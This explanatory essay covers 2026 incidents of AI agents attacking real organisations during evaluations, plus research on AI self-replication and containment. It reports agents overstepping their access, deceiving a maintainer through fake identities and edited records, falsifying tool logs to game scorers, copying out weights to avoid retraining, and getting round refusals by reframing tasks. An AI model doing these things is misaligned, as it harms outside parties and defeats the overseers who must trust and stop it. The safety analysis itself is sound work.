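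Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the connection was actually open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment to get online. In six runs, which the company groups into three incidents, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

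Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it reached | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data, in four runs | It recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran its malicious software package, and further infrastructure at one security company | The public package registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour |
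| An internal research model | One company's application, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 also shows how far an agent may go to get what it needs for a task. To get an account on the public registry, it tried several ways of raising money. All of them failed, and it eventually managed without money. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet, but it then convinced itself again that everything was simulated.

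Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is plausible for most of what happened, since Claude had instructions to break into a fictional company and a false description of its surroundings. It is less plausible for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 knew its target was real. Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, but Anthropic acknowledges that three unplanned incidents in different exercises are not a fair comparison of models.

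### The measured rate

The closest thing to a controlled measurement comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on an old and a new cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent has to work its way through, and compared the two ranges over 122 runs. The agents worked in sandboxes, but AISI gave them open internet access and had the developers' filters switched off to see what the models could do.

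AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. These counts give the following rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

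In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

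The agents had been given internet access and used it for a purpose nobody had approved, but none tried to escape from AISI's sandbox. In using that access, they also tried to gain people's cooperation, which they had not been given. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues involved legal and mostly harmless requests. Here, without being instructed to, an agent tried and failed to deceive a stranger into carrying out a harmful request.

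The 21% is not a general rate of misbehaviour for Mythos 5, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. This doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The other models didn't misbehave in any of their 44 runs, but if they all share one true rate, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

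Anthropic's review gives a far lower rate of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500). But it counted only successful intrusions into real organisations, across many different exercises, whereas AISI counted attempts in one hard exercise where every run had open internet access. The gap is a reason to distrust any single figure for how often agents overstep.

### After the summer

The incidents continued after the companies knew about them. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested these claims. The complaint also says that OpenAI had told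 investigators of more than 80 losses of control over its agents and had made 27 of them public. These were not necessarily all successful attacks.

Google's models have reportedly behaved in similar ways. A Russian-language account, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, describes an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company gave about 40 agents an impossible task, to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, for administrators' credentials and confidential test records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm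 this. Because the agents were told never to give up, the experiment is a poor guide to normal use, though a customer could easily write similar instructions.

The full extent is still unclear. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, some of which may turn out to be trivial. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Information Age reports that OpenAI spends over half a million US dollars a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for more cases.

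That search depends on AI because there is far too much material for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

### How far this was from a catastrophe

These incidents show that an agent can gain access its operator did not give it, but not that it can gain access to anything. The agents reached servers, databases and credentials, which all belong to Gil's lower level. None of the investigations reports that they gained control of a power grid, a weapon or a laboratory. Even taking over a grid would have caused a disaster of the kind Gil lists as survivable.

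Vermeer's four conditions for extinction require much more than this. The first is an objective of killing everyone, and nothing in the record resembles it. Anthropic saw no evidence in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the OpenAI agents were trying to get a better score. It is less clear what else they would have done to get it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope of their work.

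An AI would also have to control key physical systems and keep them running without people. Breaking into computers might be a step towards control, because computers run much physical equipment, but it would not provide the mines, factories and power stations needed to keep those systems running.

The evidence on concealment is the hardest to interpret. In July the agents were conspicuous because they had overloaded OpenAI's package service so badly that it failed, but they were mostly not trying to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of tool use. All the examples they found were small tests, and where agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer. Falsified records are still a concern for an operator who relies on them to supervise an agent. People eventually noticed agents that made little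 effort to avoid them, but this is little evidence of how soon they would notice an agent that tried to hide.

Some of the people closest to the events are more worried than the damage alone would justify. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Both judgements are about what more capable agents might do in similar conditions, so the small harm so far is only limited evidence against them.

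Gil's off switch worked in July once somebody knew it was needed. Finding out took three days at AISI, eleven days at OpenAI (counting from 8 July, when its agents regained internet access), and about three months for the earliest incidents at Anthropic. When the operators ended the runs, the models made no more requests, and any programs left on other people's computers could at most continue what they were already doing. Copies running elsewhere would have changed that, but Claude did not copy itself out in any of Anthropic's three incidents.

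## Can AI systems copy themselves?

Some AI systems can copy themselves in laboratory tests. Since May 2026, researchers have shown open-weight models breaking into poorly protected computers, installing themselves there and starting copies that went on to do the same. Nobody has shown this on machines with ordinary defences. In these tests, the leading closed models installed another company's open-weight model rather than themselves.

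### Five requirements

To copy itself and keep the copy running, an AI system needs its weights, a computer powerful enough to run them, and the skill to set up a working copy there. It also needs to keep access to the computer, by paying for it or by other means, and to withstand attempts to remove the copy.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so access to the weights is no obstacle to copying it. A closed model would have to steal its weights, because it runs on computers its developer controls and the agents that use it over the internet never handle the weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as hard for current models, partly because the files are very large and partly because some companies have begun to guard against it. The essay focuses more on agents such as OpenClaw, which is a program and a set of files on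 a user's machine that sends prompts to a model running elsewhere. Such an agent could copy its own files without copying the model. That is much easier, but if the model belongs to a company, the company can still block the copy from using it.

An agent can rent computing power or steal it. Renting takes money. Mythos 5 tried to raise money for an account on a public registry but failed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a more successful case from December 2025, in which researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Stealing computing power takes hacking skill but costs nothing per machine.

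Most of the experiments concern the first three requirements. Researchers know much less about whether a copy could keep access to its machine for months or survive a determined effort to remove it.

Nearly all of these studies also deal with exact copies. An exception is *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which describes tiny models of about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) that reproduce by training their offspring, which cannot simply copy the parent's file. Each model has a "genome", a piece of text that both runs as a program to set up the training and serves as the training material. The trained model then writes out the genome of the next generation, and its writing errors act as mutations. This is closer to biological reproduction than anything else described here, and it produces the variation that evolution by selection requires. But it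 takes place in a closed environment that supplies everything the models don't make themselves, and no model has to find or keep a computer.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The first experiment to attract wide attention came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the researchers gave two open-weight models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. A Llama model from Meta produced a separate working copy in 5 of 10 trials, and a Qwen model from Alibaba did so in 9 of 10. The models planned the steps themselves and dealt with obstacles, for instance by stopping conflicting programs or restarting the system. In March 2025 the group tested more systems, and a Qwen model less than half the size of the earlier one succeeded in 70% of trials.

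In both studies, the models already had access to the machine that would hold the copy. They needed no money or hacking skill, and nobody was trying to stop them. The results show that a model can install itself when told to, which is the third requirement on the list and the one most like ordinary system administration.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues covered more of the requirements with RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025. They divided replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, installing a copy and keeping it running for a long time, and wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to measure these abilities. On 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Models did consistently well at tasks such as navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled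 to install copies and to keep their access. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

By December 2025 AISI was reporting that success in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. The tasks were tested separately, so this doesn't mean a model could copy itself in 60% of attempts, and AISI cautions that passing every component would not guarantee success at the whole. A system that had to pass one task from each of the four areas, with an independent 60% chance at each, would pass all four only about 13% of the time. Ten tries per task is also generous, since a real agent whose first attempt set off an alarm might not get a second.

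### Adding the break-in

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who work with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps in sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent started on one computer with a single instruction to break into a second, obtain login details, and install a model there and the software that model needs to act as an agent. The researchers counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests.

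| Model | Runs in which it did not refuse | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
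| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and the rate for OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33% in seven. Each model had only 36 runs, so the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. But the true rate for Opus 4 is very unlikely to be above 18%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. A security expert quoted by Live Science considered this rise the new part of the study.

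The rise came from Opus 4.6 being much better than its predecessors at installing and starting a large piece of software, not from progress in hacking. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.5 had done so in all 37. Opus 4 then moved the weights across in only eight runs and got an answer from the new copy in two. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 runs, but only six copies answered.

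For the Qwen models, which had smaller context windows, the first agent handed over to a second one that handled the installation. The largest Qwen model took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent found the weights it was supposed to copy in only 12 of them. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to the agent running out of context or to transfers timing out. Better supporting software could probably prevent some of these failures without any change to the model.

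The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a computer in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Each machine had a different weakness to find. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then they stopped it.

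One success shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often it would happen. A larger series of runs gives some idea. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The researchers started each stage from a copy that had worked, so multiplying these rates gives the chance of a complete chain, about one in a thousand. If Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% chance at every step, it would complete about one chain in 27.

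### How the steps multiply

A copy exists only if every step before it worked. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and p₂ and p₃ are the chances of completing each later step once the one before has succeeded, the chance of completing all three is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

Clark, in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, applies this to a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. The worm found a weakness in about 80% of attempts, exploited it in about 53% of those, and installed a copy of itself after 88% of the successful break-ins. It therefore copied itself in about 37% of attempts (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88), even though each step succeeded more than half the time.

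The worm comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, whom Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto supervised. The 53% lies between two averages that give every target machine equal weight. Counting every attempt equally, they report that 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. The success rate for the whole chain is 39% if that share includes attempts that had already failed to find a weakness and 32% if it doesn't, so Clark's estimate is reasonable.

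The last of the three rates overstates how well the worm copied itself, for two reasons. The researchers gave the agent ready-made tools for installing its own program, because it had kept making errors when it tried. And in the main experiment, the 88% refers to copies of the agent's program, not of the model. All the agents used a shared pool of chips that the researchers ran, because they didn't have enough hardware to equip every simulated network. In a separate test on machines with suitable chips attached, the worm installed the model as well in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. Using that figure instead of the 88% lowers the chain's overall success rate to about 29%.

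A low success rate per attempt matters less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 37% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 75% after three attempts and 99% after ten. The agents that attacked Hugging Face benefited from numbers in the same way. Researchers observed how much persistence helped the worm when they released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and household-type devices, and left it alone for seven days. Over 15 runs, it took control of 23 machines on average and placed working copies on 20, or 62% of the network. In its most successful runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

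So repeated attempts turned a 37% chance into 62% coverage, well short of 99%. Presumably some machines were much harder than others, and trying again helps little against one the model can't break into.

Ordinary worms have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, and they spread much faster than Guan and colleagues' worm. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, while theirs took about five days to reach half of a small network. Guan and colleagues reply that people can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the fixed list of weaknesses it exploits, whereas theirs works out a new attack for each machine. To test this, they added three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. The agent was given the published warnings and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This supports their reply, but the worm still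 depended on other people having found and described the weaknesses first.

### Household devices

Both studies needed expensive chips. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests required two Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, and the smaller ones each ran on a single older A100. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have suitable hardware. If copies can run only in data centres, they are at least confined to places with professional administrators.

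Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether cheaper machines would be enough for an AI to copy itself. They work on the Anthropic team that tests AI for dangerous abilities. Their research, published on 12 October, consists of separate tests that news reports have sometimes treated as one.

In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar machine, from small hobbyist boards to servers. Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report, adds that the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed written advice on to the next. The model's weights didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from that advice.

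The researchers also tested speed. They spread Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 off-brand television boxes costing about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) per second. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of such replies to get into a single machine.

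According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the replication test used eight simulated Android devices in a commercial data centre, each with a way in that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on them. No other open-weight model that the team tried could complete the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

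This falls short of self-copying. The installed Llama models had little of the ability used to install them, so they were unlikely to continue the process, and switching off one server would have ended it. The underlying problem, according to Tom's Hardware, is that models that can reliably carry out the whole sequence don't fit on cheap devices. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

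Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon afterwards. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, makes the stronger prediction that small models will be able to replicate by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman's more cautious forecast is more believable, because reaching GLM-5.2's level means succeeding in a simplified test where access was left open, and a small model that reached it would still be limited by the speed of the hardware it occupied.

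Volny gives an idea of how slow that would be. Just preparing to run on a new device took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. Anthropic's researchers also estimated what such a model could do with a fleet of devices the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked television boxes and similar equipment that security researchers documented early in 2026. About 133,000 copies would fit, so there would be many devices to search, but the copies' combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100 chips.

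### Instructions and initiative

In all of these experiments, people told the models to copy themselves or built them to do so. BGR raised this objection to the Fudan study, saying it is no surprise when an AI does what it is told. Air and colleagues accept the point. They distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries), and they measured only capability.

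The evidence on whether AI systems would try to copy themselves is mixed. In a 2025 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In 2024, other researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Both studies put the models in situations designed to bring out such behaviour. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even while measured ability was rising steeply.

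Last summer's incidents are informative because nobody designed them as tests of replication. OpenAI's agents acquired whatever seemed useful for their exercises, but none of the published accounts describes an agent installing its own weights elsewhere. The likely reason is that another copy would not have helped with an exercise due to end within days. Air and colleagues expect this to change as companies train agents for longer assignments, because an agent with a distant goal does better if it lasts longer and controls more resources. The incidents make this theoretical prediction more plausible but include no example of it.

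The objection also doesn't rule out human misuse. Experts consulted by Live Science were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own, and a criminal would supply the instruction. Refusals are a weak obstacle to criminals. The largest Qwen model refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, but the researchers could get around this by presenting the task as a competition or a safety test, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

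### Easy targets and borrowed weights

The machines in these studies were unusually easy to break into. Each of Palisade's targets had one simple weakness, no monitoring or firewall, and login details stored where an intruder would find them. The agent also received the target's address. In the worm study, every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software, and each could be reached from all the others. Guan and colleagues did not measure how the worm would fare in a well-defended network where vulnerable machines are rare. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips.

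The Palisade researchers reply that hacking ability is advancing independently and that their study concerns what happens after a break-in. The attack on Hugging Face, two months after the study appeared, partly supports this. AI systems have broken into a defended organisation, and AI systems have installed themselves on machines they had broken into, but there is no published case of one system doing both. The agents in the July attack ran on closed models, so they would have had to obtain the models' weights before they could copy themselves.

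That last problem limits what the most striking figure in the field can show. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but it was installing Qwen3.5-122B from a copy that the researchers had placed on the starting machine, so by a strict definition it wasn't copying itself. Air and colleagues used closed models to estimate how well open-weight ones will do once they catch up. For that purpose it doesn't matter whose weights the agent moves, because the work is the same. The 81% is much weaker evidence that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer, since the agent didn't have to steal its own weights.

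The real cases of self-copying are therefore the Qwen models, which reached 33% at best, and the worm in its separate hardware test. Their weights are public, so copying them requires no theft, and a company's security can protect only the models whose weights it keeps private.

### Noticing a copy and removing it

The largest Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them within half an hour takes a connection of more than 500 megabits per second, and that much traffic would stand out on most home or office networks. The copy then runs on expensive chips, which someone usually monitors.

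Air and colleagues agree that such signs are detectable in principle but list several reasons people might miss them. The agents moved the files in different ways and set up each copy differently, leaving no fixed pattern to look for. In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as thousands of legitimate users do. Transfers of this size are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the ones with suitable chips. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion.

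The comparison of minutes with days is their best point, and the delays of three days at AISI and eleven at OpenAI fit it. But it is less decisive than it looks, because the ten days are a median for intruders in general, many of whom try to stay quiet. A program that keeps breaking into new machines and filling their disks gives defenders more chances to notice it. Owners of the television boxes would rarely check them, but a copy running on one would take days to produce the next.

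Even less is known about what happens once defenders start to remove copies. The worm's agents shared passwords they had found and switched to another machine's model if their own source went offline. Guan and colleagues argue that surviving copies could break into cleaned machines again, but nobody cleaned any machines during their experiment, and a real administrator would repair the weaknesses before reconnecting a machine. The researchers also deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, which a criminal would have no reason to do, so it produced regular traces that monitoring software could have picked up.

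## Does self-copying turn an AI into a threat to the species?

A copy of an AI on another computer can do only what that computer allows, so copying alone gives the AI no new power over the physical world. Copying could still make the AI more dangerous if the copies survive an attempt to shut it down, if many copies get more done than one could, or if they evolve goals that nobody chose. Gil's argument relies mainly on evolution, while most recent warnings about self-copying are about copies surviving shutdown.

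### Unplugging the data centre

Gil accepts that, in the short term, you can always unplug the data centre. This is nearly right for a model that runs only on its developer's machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of software that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. But the developer controls all of those computers and can turn them off if it has prepared to.

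A bill in the US Congress would make this preparation compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *AI models are escaping their cages* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require the leading AI companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. That ability wouldn't extend to copies on other people's computers. A developer can't recall weights it has published, and it couldn't switch off copies that a closed model had already made of itself elsewhere.

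Palisade's chain of copies crossed several borders in under three hours, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the team expects stopping such a spread to be a jurisdictional nightmare. Each country would have to find the copies on its territory and have the legal power to remove them.

### A worldwide switch-off

Gil's last resort is to shut down all the computers in the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the closest study of such a measure. Part of it covers a scenario in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes discussed this scenario for METR in 2024, well before Palisade's tests. Vermeer looked for countermeasures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

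| Measure | What it would take | What might keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land | Computers inside buildings that weaken the pulse, and systems restored from backups |
| Stopping traffic between the largest networks | Control of nearly all the biggest operators, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
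| Shutting down the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Anything that uses numerical addresses, and most other traffic for about a day |
| Disconnecting the physical links | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and near-unanimous international agreement | Satellite links, private cables and connections within countries |

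All four would greatly harm people. The internet carries signals for industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control. The explosions would probably wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer adds that such a pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than humanity's ability to keep fighting.

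An internet shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet. Vermeer considers releasing other AI programs to delete the copies or use up the computing power they need, but he regards such programs as speculative and possibly dangerous themselves. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable.

He reached this conclusion for the hardest case, an AI that could find new routes through a damaged network and run without human maintainers. Today's self-copying models are far weaker. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to individual data centres, though he thinks they would probably be critical to a wider strategy. His study is therefore a strong objection to Gil's last resort, but it doesn't show that people could not contain a more ordinary outbreak.

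Another RAND team tested how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that began in spring 2025 and included current and former officials as players. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it and have spread around the world. Players in every exercise wanted to shut down the affected systems, but they thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them foreign.

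Players also thought they would need to cooperate quickly with Beijing if a rogue AI was responsible, whereas a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and they couldn't prepare for both at once. Until they knew who was responsible, they risked choosing a response that would make the right one impossible. The exercises assumed the worldwide spread, so they are evidence about how prepared the government is, not about how likely such a spread would be.

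### Growth and removal

Nobody has to switch off the world if defenders can remove copies faster than new ones appear. Let r be the rate at which copies produce new copies, and c the rate at which defenders remove them. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((r − c) × t),

and the population doubles every ln 2 / (r − c) days. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the copies would double every five days if nobody interfered. Then r is about 14% a day, and the outcome depends on c as follows.

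| Share of copies removed per day | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 0% | Doubles every 5 days |
| 5% | Doubles about every 8 days |
| 10% | Doubles about every 18 days |
| 13% | Doubles about every 80 days |
| 15% | Halves about every 61 days |
| 20% | Halves about every 11 days |

If c is above roughly 14%, the population shrinks until it dies out. Defenders therefore win if they remove half of any group of copies in less time than the group would take to double. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, which would be too slow. If removing half the copies took ten days, c would be about 7%, and the population would still double every ten days.

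A narrow margin also makes the campaign much longer. At 15% a day, it would take almost three years to reduce 100,000 copies to one, compared with about ten weeks at 30%. Both estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes the last copies are as easy to find as the first. In practice, defenders would clear the obvious copies early and be left with those on machines nobody checks or in countries that don't cooperate.

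Five days is a reasonable guess for cheap household devices, since the larger model in Anthropic's tests needed three to six days just to prepare to run on a new one. It would be far too long for machines with data-centre chips. Palisade's copies took less than an hour each, so defenders would have to remove half of them within the hour to keep up. But such machines are much scarcer, and people usually monitor them.

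### The ceiling

Exponential growth stops when the suitable hardware runs out. Kimwolf, the hijacked network that Anthropic's researchers used as a yardstick, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. The network has room for about 133,000 copies, so a single copy doubling every five days would fill it in 17 doublings, or 85 days. In practice it would take longer, because free devices become harder to find as the network fills up.

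Removal lowers the ceiling as well as slowing the growth. If new copies appear more slowly in proportion to the share of devices already taken, and the AI can retake a cleaned device, the population settles at

K × (1 − c / r),

where K is the number of copies the hardware can hold. With K at 133,000, r at 14% and c at 10%, this comes to about 37,000 copies. If owners also repaired each cleaned device so that the AI couldn't return, K itself would fall.

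These numbers are less alarming when converted into computing power. The whole fleet would have at most the power of about 40 H100 chips, and 37,000 copies would have that of about 11. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests needed two H100s, so the full fleet would match about 20 machines running that model. A stronger model would need more chips. An expert quoted by Live Science thinks it is currently infeasible for a system as powerful as Mythos to replicate itself because of the resources required.

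A population of AIs that spreads slowly could still be very hard to get rid of. Anthropic has warned, according to The Straits Times, that replicating models would have no central switch-off point. The researchers cited by Cybernews consider several possibilities, including a slow "digital slime mold", a skilled hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. They recommend making systems harder to invade and preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

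Agents such as OpenClaw, which can copy themselves without copying a model, face a different limit, set by the companies whose models they use. One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects them to fill any suitable niche almost at once because copying them takes so few resources. The essay does not present them as a likely existential threat, though it compares the difficulty of shutting them down to that of stopping computer viruses.

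### Copies that owners make

An AI can become numerous without copying itself. Its owner can start as many copies as there are chips to run them, and has good commercial reasons to do so. OpenAI itself, for example, started the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Companies also give their copies more valuable work than any hijacked television box could do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company uses Claude to speed up its engineering and research, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

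So the most capable copies run in data centres where their owners can switch them off, while the copies that would be hardest to switch off run on hardware too weak for them to be very capable. A population like Karnofsky's, with human-level skill and planetary numbers, would most likely first exist inside companies, because only they have enough chips to run it. If it turned against its owners, the outcome would depend on how soon they noticed and whether it had prepared a way to escape. It would use self-copying to escape, since the companies would already be running the large population.

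Open-weight models weaken this separation. A government or a criminal group with its own data centre can run thousands of copies that nobody else can switch off, even if none of the copies can replicate itself. The rest of the world would have to deal with the people who own the data centre.

Copies of an AI don't necessarily share a purpose either. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three instances of the same Claude model conflicting instructions for rewriting a shared piece of software. The instances attacked one another with self-spreading programs. The July agents, whose exercises gave them the same problem, pooled their efforts. Treating a million copies as one adversary therefore assumes that their goals are compatible. Copies scattered over millions of devices would also find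 it harder to communicate.

### Do copies evolve?

For natural selection, it isn't enough that copies differ and spread unequally. It also requires inheritance, which means that offspring have to resemble their parents. A simple form of an equation by the geneticist George Price shows how these conditions fit together. Let z be some trait, such as how much computing power a copy takes, and w the number of copies that an individual leaves. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, its average changes in one generation by

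Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance measures how far individuals with more of the trait also leave more copies. Among identical copies, z is the same for everyone, the covariance is zero, and nothing changes however fast the population grows.

Computers check files for errors, so a model's fixed weights can go through a thousand generations of copying without a single number changing. The tiny models that reproduce by training their offspring are an exception, but only inside their closed environment.

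An agent consists of more than its weights. Its instructions, stored notes and surrounding software can all differ between copies and be passed on. A comment on *Adaptive agentic worms are here* compares this to human culture, which has made people far more capable while their brains have stayed mostly the same. Researchers can already use such variation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that evolved the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than its weights.

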